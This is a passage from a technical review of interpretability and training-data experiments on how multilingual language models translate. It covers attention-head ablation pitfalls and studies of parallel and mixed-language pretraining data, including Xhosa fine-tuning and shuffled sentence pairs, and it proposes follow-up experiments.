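| Paraphrasing French | Using the meaning and writing French | Harm | Little harm |

Only the two paraphrase tasks distinguish the accounts. Using both also guards against the simpler explanation that the heads help only with English input or only with French output.

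Paraphrase is difficult to test because models not trained to follow instructions may just repeat the source with a word or two changed. Measuring the probability of a reference paraphrase is therefore better than grading the model's output, and the references should share few words with the source. Paraphrase can be scored with the same difference in log-probability that Brinton and colleagues used to find their attention heads, which puts it on the same scale as translation. Subtracting the score after a mismatched source also removes much of the effect of fluency.

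The experiment should also test the reverse: if A is true, removing heads found by changing the source sentence in paraphrase prompts should harm translation. If removing each set of heads harmed only its own task, that double dissociation would be good evidence for C. Harm to both tasks could still come from a mechanism that serves every kind of restating and nothing else, so question answering remains a useful further comparison.

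### What replaces the missing output

The choice of average may have affected the GlobalMMLU result. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes a head's output as its average over some reference prompts plus the current prompt's deviation from that average. On a translation prompt, mean ablation with translation averages removes only the deviation.

An exam question is different. If its output is $\mu_{\text{exam}} + \delta$, replacing it with the translation average $\mu_{\text{trans}}$ changes it by

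$$(\mu_{\text{trans}} - \mu_{\text{exam}}) - \delta.$$

The ablation removes the particulars of the question, $\delta$, but it also inserts an average output from translation. Lasnier and colleagues made Gemma translate by adding averages of this kind, so some of the damage to exam answers could come from a misplaced translation signal. That would exaggerate how much the two tasks share. Brinton and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing heads that respond to the content of the source sentence, but a head can carry both content and signal. Their random heads also received translation averages, but those averages may have carried much less of the signal.

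Feucht and colleagues avoided this problem by using averages from ordinary text for every task. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) offers another solution, using averages over task prompts when testing tasks and over natural text when measuring how well the model predicts ordinary documents. An average from a task's own prompts preserves that task's signal, while an average from ordinary text may remove it. Repeating the GlobalMMLU test with both would show how much of the damage depends on this choice.

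Even with well-chosen averages, the same procedure can remove different amounts of information in different tasks. Ahmad and colleagues studied pairs of true and false statements and measured how much of the difference between them an ablation removes. If a component's activation is $a$ on the true statement and $a'$ on the false one, then setting it to $v$ leaves a signal of strength

$$\lambda = \frac{2v - a - a'}{a - a'}.$$

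The intact model has $\lambda = 1$, and $\lambda = 0$ means the component no longer favours either answer. If $a$ is 8, $a'$ is 2, and the average over all statements is 7, mean ablation leaves two thirds of the signal, while setting the activation to zero gives $\lambda = -1.67$, which reverses the signal. A head could therefore look essential for translation and unimportant for exam questions only because the ablation removed more of its signal in translation.

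### Backup components

Other components can also make up for a missing head. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing the five heads most active in repeating earlier text eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit models get from repetition. If a model has backup components for grammar but none for translation, a head used for both tasks will look specific to translation.

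Backups are hard to find by removing one head at a time, because they do little while the main heads are working. GPT-2 small has eight known backups for one task. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked heads by how much removing each one damaged the intact model, a known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time, not much better than chance. Ranking heads by how much their importance grew after the main heads were removed raised this to 94%.

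Ahmad and colleagues argue that apparent repair often isn't a response to damage. In their experiments, many components in the intact model already counteracted the main signal in proportion to its strength. Removing the signal also removes this opposition, so the output changes less than expected. Both explanations support removing heads in increasing numbers in translation experiments and comparing the tasks over the whole range. Brinton and colleagues did this for English, French and German with Llama and found that the effect grew steadily with the number of heads removed.

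### Scores that can't fall

Accuracy can fail to show damage from an ablation, which may have happened on the benchmarks that Laiyk and colleagues used. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested GPT-2 small on an arithmetic task where it scored 0% and a copying task where it scored 99.5%. No ablation can lower a score of 0%, and a score near 100% falls noticeably only when the damage is large. Log-probability can show damage in both cases, so the margins that Brinton and colleagues used for grammar and exam questions were a good choice. But they measured translation in BLEU, and would need the log-probability of the reference translation to compare it directly with the other tasks.

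Even with a continuous score, it can remain unclear whether components are specific to one task. Huang selected five heads on half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of these heads lowered the correct word's log-probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads. Removing the heads also harmed copying more than arithmetic, by 0.139, but about 8% of random sets had a difference at least that large. In a larger repeat of the experiment, the difference fell to 0.056, and about 27% of random sets matched it. The heads clearly mattered for copying, but the experiment didn't show that they were specific to it.

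Huang also found a programming error that is easy to make. A layer mixes the outputs of its heads before adding them to the residual stream, so code that sets part of the output to zero after this mixing doesn't remove any single head. In GPT-2 small, the top five heads in the resulting ranking included none of the top five in the correct ranking.

### Choosing the control heads

Random heads are a weak control when the chosen heads are among the most influential in the model. If Llama's strongest translation head is also unusually influential on other tasks, removing it will harm most tasks more than removing a typical head does. The comparison with random heads would then make general damage look like evidence of shared computation.

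Two easy improvements are to draw the random heads from outside the selected sets and to average over several draws, as *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) does. Excluding the selected heads matters when they are concentrated in a few layers. If all ten were in two layers of Llama, which have 64 heads between them, a random draw of ten from those layers would include one or two of the selected heads on average. When the selected set is very large, the same layers may not have enough other heads for a separate control. In one model, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* identified a set of 443 heads that filled more than half of 17 layers, so the control had to reuse 222 of them.

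Matching the control for importance takes more work. One way is to use the leading heads for an unrelated task, as Li and Subramani did when they compared the damage from removing different tasks' circuits. They also removed only the components that were in one task's circuit but not another's. This still harmed other tasks about as much as the circuit's own task, except when they removed the addition components, which reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on the other tasks. So even components that appear in only one of two circuits may not be specific to a task.

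One could also remove control heads from the same layers as the translation heads, choosing ones whose removal makes ordinary text as hard to predict as removing the translation heads does, but has little effect on translation. If this reduced the GlobalMMLU margin as much as removing the translation heads, the reduction would no longer be evidence that translation and answering exam questions share a representation of content.

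## Changing the training data

Changing the training data tests where a model's ability to translate comes from. Brinton and colleagues predicted that ordinary text in a language the model handles poorly would improve translation nearly as much as parallel data, which pairs text with its translation, and they reported this result for Xhosa. This suggests that models barely need translated text. But Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, found that models translate far worse if their training text contains no documents that mix languages, which suggests that they do need it.

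### Ordinary Xhosa text against sentence pairs

Brinton and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and the 3-billion-parameter Tiny Aya on a further 100 million tokens. In one condition, 80% of the text was ordinary Xhosa and 20% was English, French and German, a "replay" portion meant to stop the models forgetting those languages. In the other condition, the text was Xhosa sentences paired with their English translations, in both directions. Training changed only small added matrices and left the models' own weights fixed. At test time, the prompt included a few example translations for every model.

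If $b$ is the BLEU score before this training, $u$ the score after ordinary text and $p$ the score after sentence pairs, then the share of the gain that ordinary text recovers is

$$\frac{u - b}{p - b}.$$

Brinton and colleagues report the first two shares in this table, and the others follow from the scores in their appendix:

| Model and direction | Before | Ordinary text | Sentence pairs | Share of the gain |
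|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Xhosa to English | 16.84 | 24.81 | 24.88 | 99% |
| Tiny Aya, Xhosa to English | 23.46 | 26.64 | 27.80 | 73% |
| Llama, English to Xhosa | 1.39 | 2.49 | 4.25 | 38% |
| Llama, French to Xhosa | 0.57 | 1.24 | 1.60 | 65% |
| Llama, German to Xhosa | 0.91 | 1.95 | 1.85 | 111% |
| Tiny Aya, English to Xhosa | 2.47 | 4.00 | 3.79 | 116% |

The shares are less precise than they look, because small errors in the scores change them a lot. If Llama's score after training on sentence pairs had been one point higher, its share would have been 88% instead of 99%. The same change would have lowered Tiny Aya's share from 73% to 60%.

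The scores for translation into Xhosa are too close to zero to support a firm conclusion. BLEU scores also tend to be especially low for Xhosa, which builds long words out of prefixes and stems. A score such as chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters, would give credit for partly correct words.

Account D, in which each language pair has its own mapping, would predict one pattern in Llama's scores for translation into Xhosa. Training on English-Xhosa sentence pairs added 2.86 points when translating from English, but about one point from French or German. If the pairs had only taught Llama to write better Xhosa, the gains should have been more even, as they were after training on ordinary text (1.10 from English, 0.67 from French and 1.04 from German). Tiny Aya's scores don't show this pattern, so it may be noise.

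### Whether the comparison was fair

The two conditions differed in the amount of Xhosa as well as in the pairing. Ordinary text gave the models about 80 million tokens of Xhosa. The sentence pairs split their 100 million tokens between two languages, so even if two thirds of them were Xhosa, the models got only about 67 million. The extra Xhosa could explain some of the apparent success of unpaired text.

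Brinton and colleagues acknowledge that only the ordinary text included replay. After training on sentence pairs, Llama's French-to-English score fell from 43.27 to 38.87 and its German-to-English score fell from 42.69 to 39.80. After training on ordinary text, these scores were 42.28 and 42.76. Whatever damaged translation from French and German may also have held back translation from Xhosa. If the sentence pairs had included replay, Llama might have scored well above 24.88 after training on them, and the share would then be lower than 99%.

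Brinton and colleagues also repeated the procedure with German and Thai, which Llama already translated well. Training on ordinary text had little effect. Training on sentence pairs lowered the English-to-Thai score from 15.21 to 10.31, although the pairs included examples of translation in that direction. These pairs are therefore a weak standard of comparison, and the Xhosa pairs may have had similar faults.

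The Xhosa gain is harder to interpret because training on ordinary German text also raised Llama's Xhosa-to-English score, from 16.84 to 19.13. That increase is more than a quarter of the gain from ordinary Xhosa text, and it can't come from better knowledge of Xhosa. Ordinary Thai text had no such effect (16.75). The German result might be random variation between training runs, and repeating the runs would show whether it is.

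Even so, a gain of eight BLEU points is large, and Llama made it without training on new translations. Accounts A, B and C all predict this. Account D fits less well, but it isn't ruled out. Llama scored 16.84 before this gain, so it might already have had a mapping from Xhosa to English that worked badly only because the model misread the Xhosa.

### Translations that nobody added on purpose

Llama could translate before this experiment began, and it may have learned to do so from translations in its original training text. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, looked for such text in the training data of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. PaLM's developers had not deliberately included translation examples, but 1.4% of the training documents (or fragments of them) contained two languages, and 0.34% contained at least one sentence together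 with its translation. The data included more than 30 million translation pairs between English and 44 other languages.

The number of documents containing translations correlated strongly (0.938) with the amount of single-language text. This supports the objection to predicting BLEU from ability in each language, which is that more text in a language usually comes with more translations. It also matters for fine-tuning experiments, because ordinary web text in Xhosa may include some English translations unless researchers filter them out.

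Briakou and colleagues then trained smaller models with and without these translations, which made up about 0.5% of the training examples. They replaced the removed examples with other bilingual text. For translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, with five examples in the prompt, the average score of a 1-billion-parameter model fell by 40%, from 14.8 to 8.9. An 8-billion-parameter model's score fell by only 10%, from 30.4 to 27.4. Both models trained on the same amount of text, which was probably too little for the larger one, so the comparison doesn't show how much a fully trained model of that size would lose.

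### Removing documents that mix languages

Shao and colleagues made a more thorough test. They combined 60 billion tokens of English web text with the same amount of French, German or Spanish. To find mixed documents, they had software estimate the language of each sentence and computed the entropy of each document's language shares. Documents above 0.1 became candidates, a low threshold that a document can pass with only about 2% of its text in the second language. Llama-3.3-70B then checked the candidates and sorted the confirmed ones, about 2% of the corpus, into three groups:

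- Parallel documents, 14% of the total, contain a text and its translation, such as a thesis with abstracts in two languages.
- Code-switching documents, 72%, use both languages for related but different content, such as a forum discussion or an article with foreign quotations.
- Miscellaneous documents, 14%, combine unrelated text, such as an English article with a French notice about Flash Player.

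For each language pair they trained four models with 1.35 billion parameters from scratch. One had the full corpus and one had no mixed documents. The other two had only the parallel or only the code-switching documents put back. These are the BLEU scores:

| Direction | Full corpus | No mixed documents | Parallel put back | Code-switching put back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 16.2 | 5.0 | 17.0 | 4.6 |
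| German to English | 24.6 | 14.5 | 21.3 | 14.9 |
| English to Spanish | 17.7 | 6.6 | 17.3 | 11.4 |
| Spanish to English | 21.4 | 8.3 | 20.1 | 16.0 |
| English to French | 25.4 | 12.1 | 22.7 | 17.4 |
| French to English | 28.6 | 15.3 | 28.8 | 18.7 |
| Average, as reported | 22.3 | 9.8 | 20.2 | 12.4 |

The last three averages don't match the rows above them, which average 10.3, 21.2 and 13.8. Either set supports the main finding that removing the mixed documents more than halved the score, and putting back the parallel ones, about 0.3% of the corpus, restored nearly all of it.

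Shao and colleagues conclude that code-switching text contributes little. This is true for German, but with it the Spanish-to-English score nearly doubled and the English-to-French score rose by more than five points. Some code-switching documents may contain translated phrases or quotations, which would make them partly parallel.

### Two ways in which the translations failed

To find out what went wrong, Shao and colleagues examined 1,000 translations from English to German by each model. The model trained on the full corpus wrote German 86.6% of the time, compared with 43.6% for the model trained without mixed documents. Most of the latter's other outputs were in English. Restoring only the parallel documents raised the share of German outputs to 89.7%, while restoring only the code-switching documents raised it to 45.2%.

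Writing in the wrong language explains only part of the loss. Among outputs that were in German, the model trained without mixed documents still scored only 7.7 BLEU, compared with 17.4 for the model trained on the full corpus. A caption in the paper gives 18.5 and 25.1, which would make the loss 26% rather than 56%. The lower pair fits the overall scores of 5.0 and 16.2 better, since untranslated English adds almost nothing to BLEU.

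Shao and colleagues also read 100 of the German outputs from the model trained without mixed documents. These usually kept the main statement but lost details. One left out "immediately" from "The students should receive a grant immediately". Another described a man who was a hero "to his kids and his wife" as a hero to his family and his wife.

The English outputs and the missing details suggest different causes. A model that leaves a sentence in English may lack a strong enough task signal, such as those Lasnier and colleagues found in Gemma's language heads. A model that writes German but omits "immediately" has the signal but loses content. Both failures lower BLEU, so a low score alone can't show that the model lacks a shared representation.

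### Sentences stay aligned better than words

Shao and colleagues then used retrieval by cosine similarity to match 3,000 sentences and 2,000 words to their translations. The figures are percentages of items matched correctly:

| Layer (0–23) | Sentences, full corpus | Sentences, no mixed documents | Words, full corpus | Words, no mixed documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60.6 | 55.9 | 40.7 | 19.7 |
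| 12 | 93.7 | 92.5 | 68.7 | 55.1 |
| 23 | 81.2 | 79.4 | 25.5 | 18.4 |

They conclude that training on single-language text is enough to align the meanings of sentences across languages, but not the meanings of words. If so, the shared representation forms without parallel data but is too coarse to determine exact wording.

However, sentence retrieval is an easier test than word retrieval. The other 2,999 sentences are about other things, so the model can match the sentence about the grant to its translation without encoding "immediately". A single word has no context to identify it, and the candidates may include close synonyms and related words. The sentence representations may therefore have lost as much detail as the word representations without any effect on retrieval. Adding candidates that differ from the correct translation only in such a detail would test this.

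### What the stable scores can show

Translation scores collapsed, but most other scores hardly changed. Shao and colleagues took this to mean that understanding and reasoning across languages don't need bilingual text. If only translation depends on parallel data, that looks like evidence for a mechanism used for translation alone, as in account C.

Several of the stable scores were close to chance, though, so they had little room to fall. PAWS-X asks whether two sentences are paraphrases, so guessing gives 50%, and the models scored between 47.9% and 55.5%. On ARC, a set of science questions that mostly have four options, the German scores ranged from 22.9% to 25.2%. Other scores were further above chance, such as about 62% on choosing the right ending for a Spanish story, where guessing gives 50%. Scores also varied for no obvious reason. For example, accuracy on a French pronoun test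 rose from 61.5% to 66.3% when the mixed documents were removed.

A more basic problem is that these tests give the model questions and answers in one language. A model with entirely separate representations for English and French could do equally well on them. Stable scores therefore can't show that a shared representation survived.

Question answering across languages is a better comparison. In a test adapted from the XQuAD dataset, the passage was in one language and the question and answer were in the other. The share of exactly correct answers fell from 30.4% to 27.5% without mixed documents, and rose to 31.7% when the parallel ones were put back. In MLQA, where only the question was in the other language, the share went from 21.7% to 23.2%.

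These tasks require the model to use content from one language to process text in another, so their small losses fit account C better than the single-language scores do. But a question may need only part of the content, and many answers in such tests are names, dates or numbers that look similar in both languages. A German question about when the students should receive the grant would be harder to answer from a coarse representation. If the model answered such questions correctly but still left "immediately" out of its translations, the detail must have been available, and something specific to translation would be causing the omission.

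### Learning to translate and getting better at it

The experiments on Xhosa and on mixed documents are compatible because they concern different stages of learning. Shao and colleagues tested whether small models learn to translate without bilingual text. Brinton and colleagues improved models that could already translate. Models could need parallel text to build a shared representation, but then need only ordinary text in a new language to connect that language to it. The same sequence is possible under account C, with parallel text building a translation mechanism that later works for Xhosa too.

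An experiment by Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining*, covers both stages. They trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on English web documents and machine translations of them into French. In paired training, each document and its translation followed one another in the same training sequence. In separate training, the model saw the same collection of documents, but sampled independently. Some models switched method for the last 20 billion of 120 billion tokens:

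| Training | BLEU | Average accuracy on language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Separate throughout | 19.25 | 47.74% |
| Paired throughout | 14.23 | 46.18% |
| Separate, then paired | 22.34 | 47.59% |
| Paired, then separate | 34.03 | 47.79% |

A model already trained on pairs benefited far more from 20 billion tokens of separate documents than from 20 billion more tokens of pairs. One would expect this if pairs help a model acquire translation and ordinary text then improves it.

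The size of the difference is somewhat uncertain. Models that switched method also restarted their learning-rate schedule, which can raise scores by itself, so the fairest comparison is between the two models that switched (34.03 and 22.34). Scores under paired training were also erratic, dropping to 0.24 BLEU after 80 billion tokens and then recovering. This suggests that the model sometimes failed to follow the prompt, and training on separate documents may have fixed that failure rather than improved the model's reading or writing.

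Huang and colleagues provide some evidence on this point by measuring how well the models predict a fixed passage. During the final stage of separate training, the models got better at predicting text in one language, but seeing its translation beforehand helped them less. BLEU still rose throughout. Translation therefore seems to have improved because the models wrote better or used the prompt better, rather than because they drew more on the source.

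Ordinary text did less well when the starting model was English-only. Nguyen, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *OpenSeal*, continued training the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on 10 billion tokens to add ten languages, mostly from Southeast Asia. Ordinary text in those languages gave average scores of 12.51 from English and 14.50 into English, compared with 24.12 and 26.24 for sentence pairs. Ordinary text therefore gave at most 52% of the gain from sentence pairs when translating from English, and at most 55% when translating into English. These limits assume that OLMo's starting scores were zero, and higher starting scores would make the shares smaller.

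Nguyen and colleagues gave both conditions the same proportion of English replay, which removes one of the problems with the Xhosa comparison. The pairs also contained less text in the new languages than the ordinary text did, so their advantage isn't due to quantity. But the pairs and the ordinary text came from different collections, and some of the pairs' advantage may come from the model's familiarity with their layout, which was the same as that of the test prompts.

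The low share doesn't contradict Brinton and colleagues' prediction, which assumes that the model already has multilingual representations, but it does limit how far the Xhosa result generalises. *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation* (2024) reports a similar result for Japanese. Adding parallel text to ordinary text improved translation by 9–24% from English and 14–51% into English, but produced no consistent gain on other tasks.

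### The same sentences with the pairing broken

Ordinary text and sentence pairs differ in several ways, such as their topics, the quality of the writing and the amount of each language. A better control uses the same sentences in both conditions and changes only whether each one appears beside its translation.

Qorib, Li and Ng (2025), in *Just Go Parallel*, ran this control while training 1.1-billion-parameter models from scratch on 167 billion tokens of mostly English text. About 4.5 billion tokens were Indonesian–English and Chinese–English sentence pairs. In one version they kept the pairs intact. In another they shuffled the English sentences, so that each Indonesian or Chinese sentence preceded a random English one. A third version left out the English halves, and a fourth had no added pairs or foreign text. These are the BLEU scores with five examples in the prompt:

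| Added text | English to Indonesian | Indonesian to English | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.60 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Foreign halves only | 2.49 | 9.75 | 1.73 | 4.25 |
| Pairs broken | 3.31 | 13.90 | 3.76 | 2.69 |
| Pairs intact | 31.80 | 33.66 | 23.21 | 12.51 |

Changing only the order of the sentences made a large difference, but scores on English common-sense questions were similar, at 50.64% with broken pairs and 51.33% with intact ones.

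Besides withholding information, shuffling the pairs may interfere with learning to translate. If every Indonesian sentence precedes an unrelated English one, the model can learn to ignore the Indonesian when it predicts the English, but translation requires using it. Huang and colleagues avoided most of this problem by sampling whole documents independently. Their model with separate documents reached 22.43 BLEU after 200 billion tokens, although training never systematically placed a translation beside its source.

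That model also used text in one language to predict text in the other. When the researchers blocked attention from French sentences to their English counterparts in the middle layers, prediction loss rose by 0.40 nats (natural-log units) per token more than when they blocked attention to an unrelated English text. For models that had trained on pairs, the figure was 0.62 to 0.73. Some of this effect probably comes from copying names and numbers. Still, the model developed a considerable ability to connect the two languages without adjacent translations in its training data.

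In a further experiment, Qorib and colleagues separated knowledge of a language from the ability to translate it. At the end of a model's training, they gave it translation pairs in one direction only, from English to Indonesian. It scored 44.32 in that direction but 0.14 in reverse, worse than a model trained without any pairs. It had still learned some Indonesian, since it answered 55.34% of Indonesian common-sense questions correctly. A model trained on English-to-Chinese pairs answered 49.96% correctly, no better than the 50% expected from guessing.

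The model's failure to translate in reverse seems to count against account A, because if translation required only reading Indonesian and writing English, the model should have managed at least a little. But it often produced nonsense, and the fact that it did worse than the untrained model suggests that it had learned to respond to every such prompt as it had during training. It might still represent the relevant content internally. One way to check would be to move activations from its Indonesian prompts into English question-answering prompts.

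Qorib and colleagues also found that, among words of similar frequency, the model trained without added pairs was more likely to correctly translate those that had appeared in the same stretch of 2,048 tokens as their translations. This would be surprising if parallel text taught only a general translation skill, which should extend to words the model had never seen translated. However, this model's BLEU scores were around 1 or 2, so many of the words it translated correctly may have been names or words spelled the same in both languages. Such words are also especially likely to appear near their translations.

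### What broken pairs would show in a trained model

Training a model from scratch can't distinguish between the accounts. Even under account A, the model has to learn the shared representation, and intact pairs could make that much easier. The control is more useful in a model that can already translate, such as Llama in the Xhosa experiment.

An experimenter would train one copy of Llama on Xhosa–English sentence pairs and another on the same sentences, with the two halves of each pair in separate training sequences. Both copies would get the same replay text. The separated sentences shouldn't have labels or be paired with random sentences, since that might teach the model to ignore the source sentence. A third copy could train on the Xhosa halves of some pairs and the English halves of others, so that no sentence has its translation anywhere in the training set. The test prompts should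 use a different layout from the training pairs, so that familiarity with the layout doesn't raise the score.

The experimenter would then measure how much better the copy with intact pairs translates, and in which directions. Testing only Xhosa and English wouldn't be enough. The copies should also translate between Xhosa and French, which tests a new combination that includes Xhosa, and between Thai and French, which tests whether the pairs improved translation in general:

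| What limits translation from and into Xhosa | Advantage for Xhosa–English | For Xhosa–French | For Thai–French |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability to read and write Xhosa (A) | Small | Small | None |
| A shared representation too coarse for exact Xhosa wording (A) | Large | Large | None |
| A translation signal or mechanism that needs more training (B or C) | Large | Large | Large |
| A missing mapping between Xhosa and English (D) | Large | None | None |

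Accounts B and C predict a general advantage only if Llama's signal or mechanism is still weak. If it is already good, they predict the same small differences as the first row, so this experiment can't distinguish them from A. Starting from a model that translates less well would make the test more sensitive.

A large advantage for both Xhosa pairs but not for Thai–French would support Shao and colleagues' explanation of their own results, which is that parallel text makes the match between languages more exact. The experimenter could confirm this by asking questions in English about small details in Xhosa passages. If intact pairs had refined the representation itself, the answers should improve too, even though the task isn't translation.
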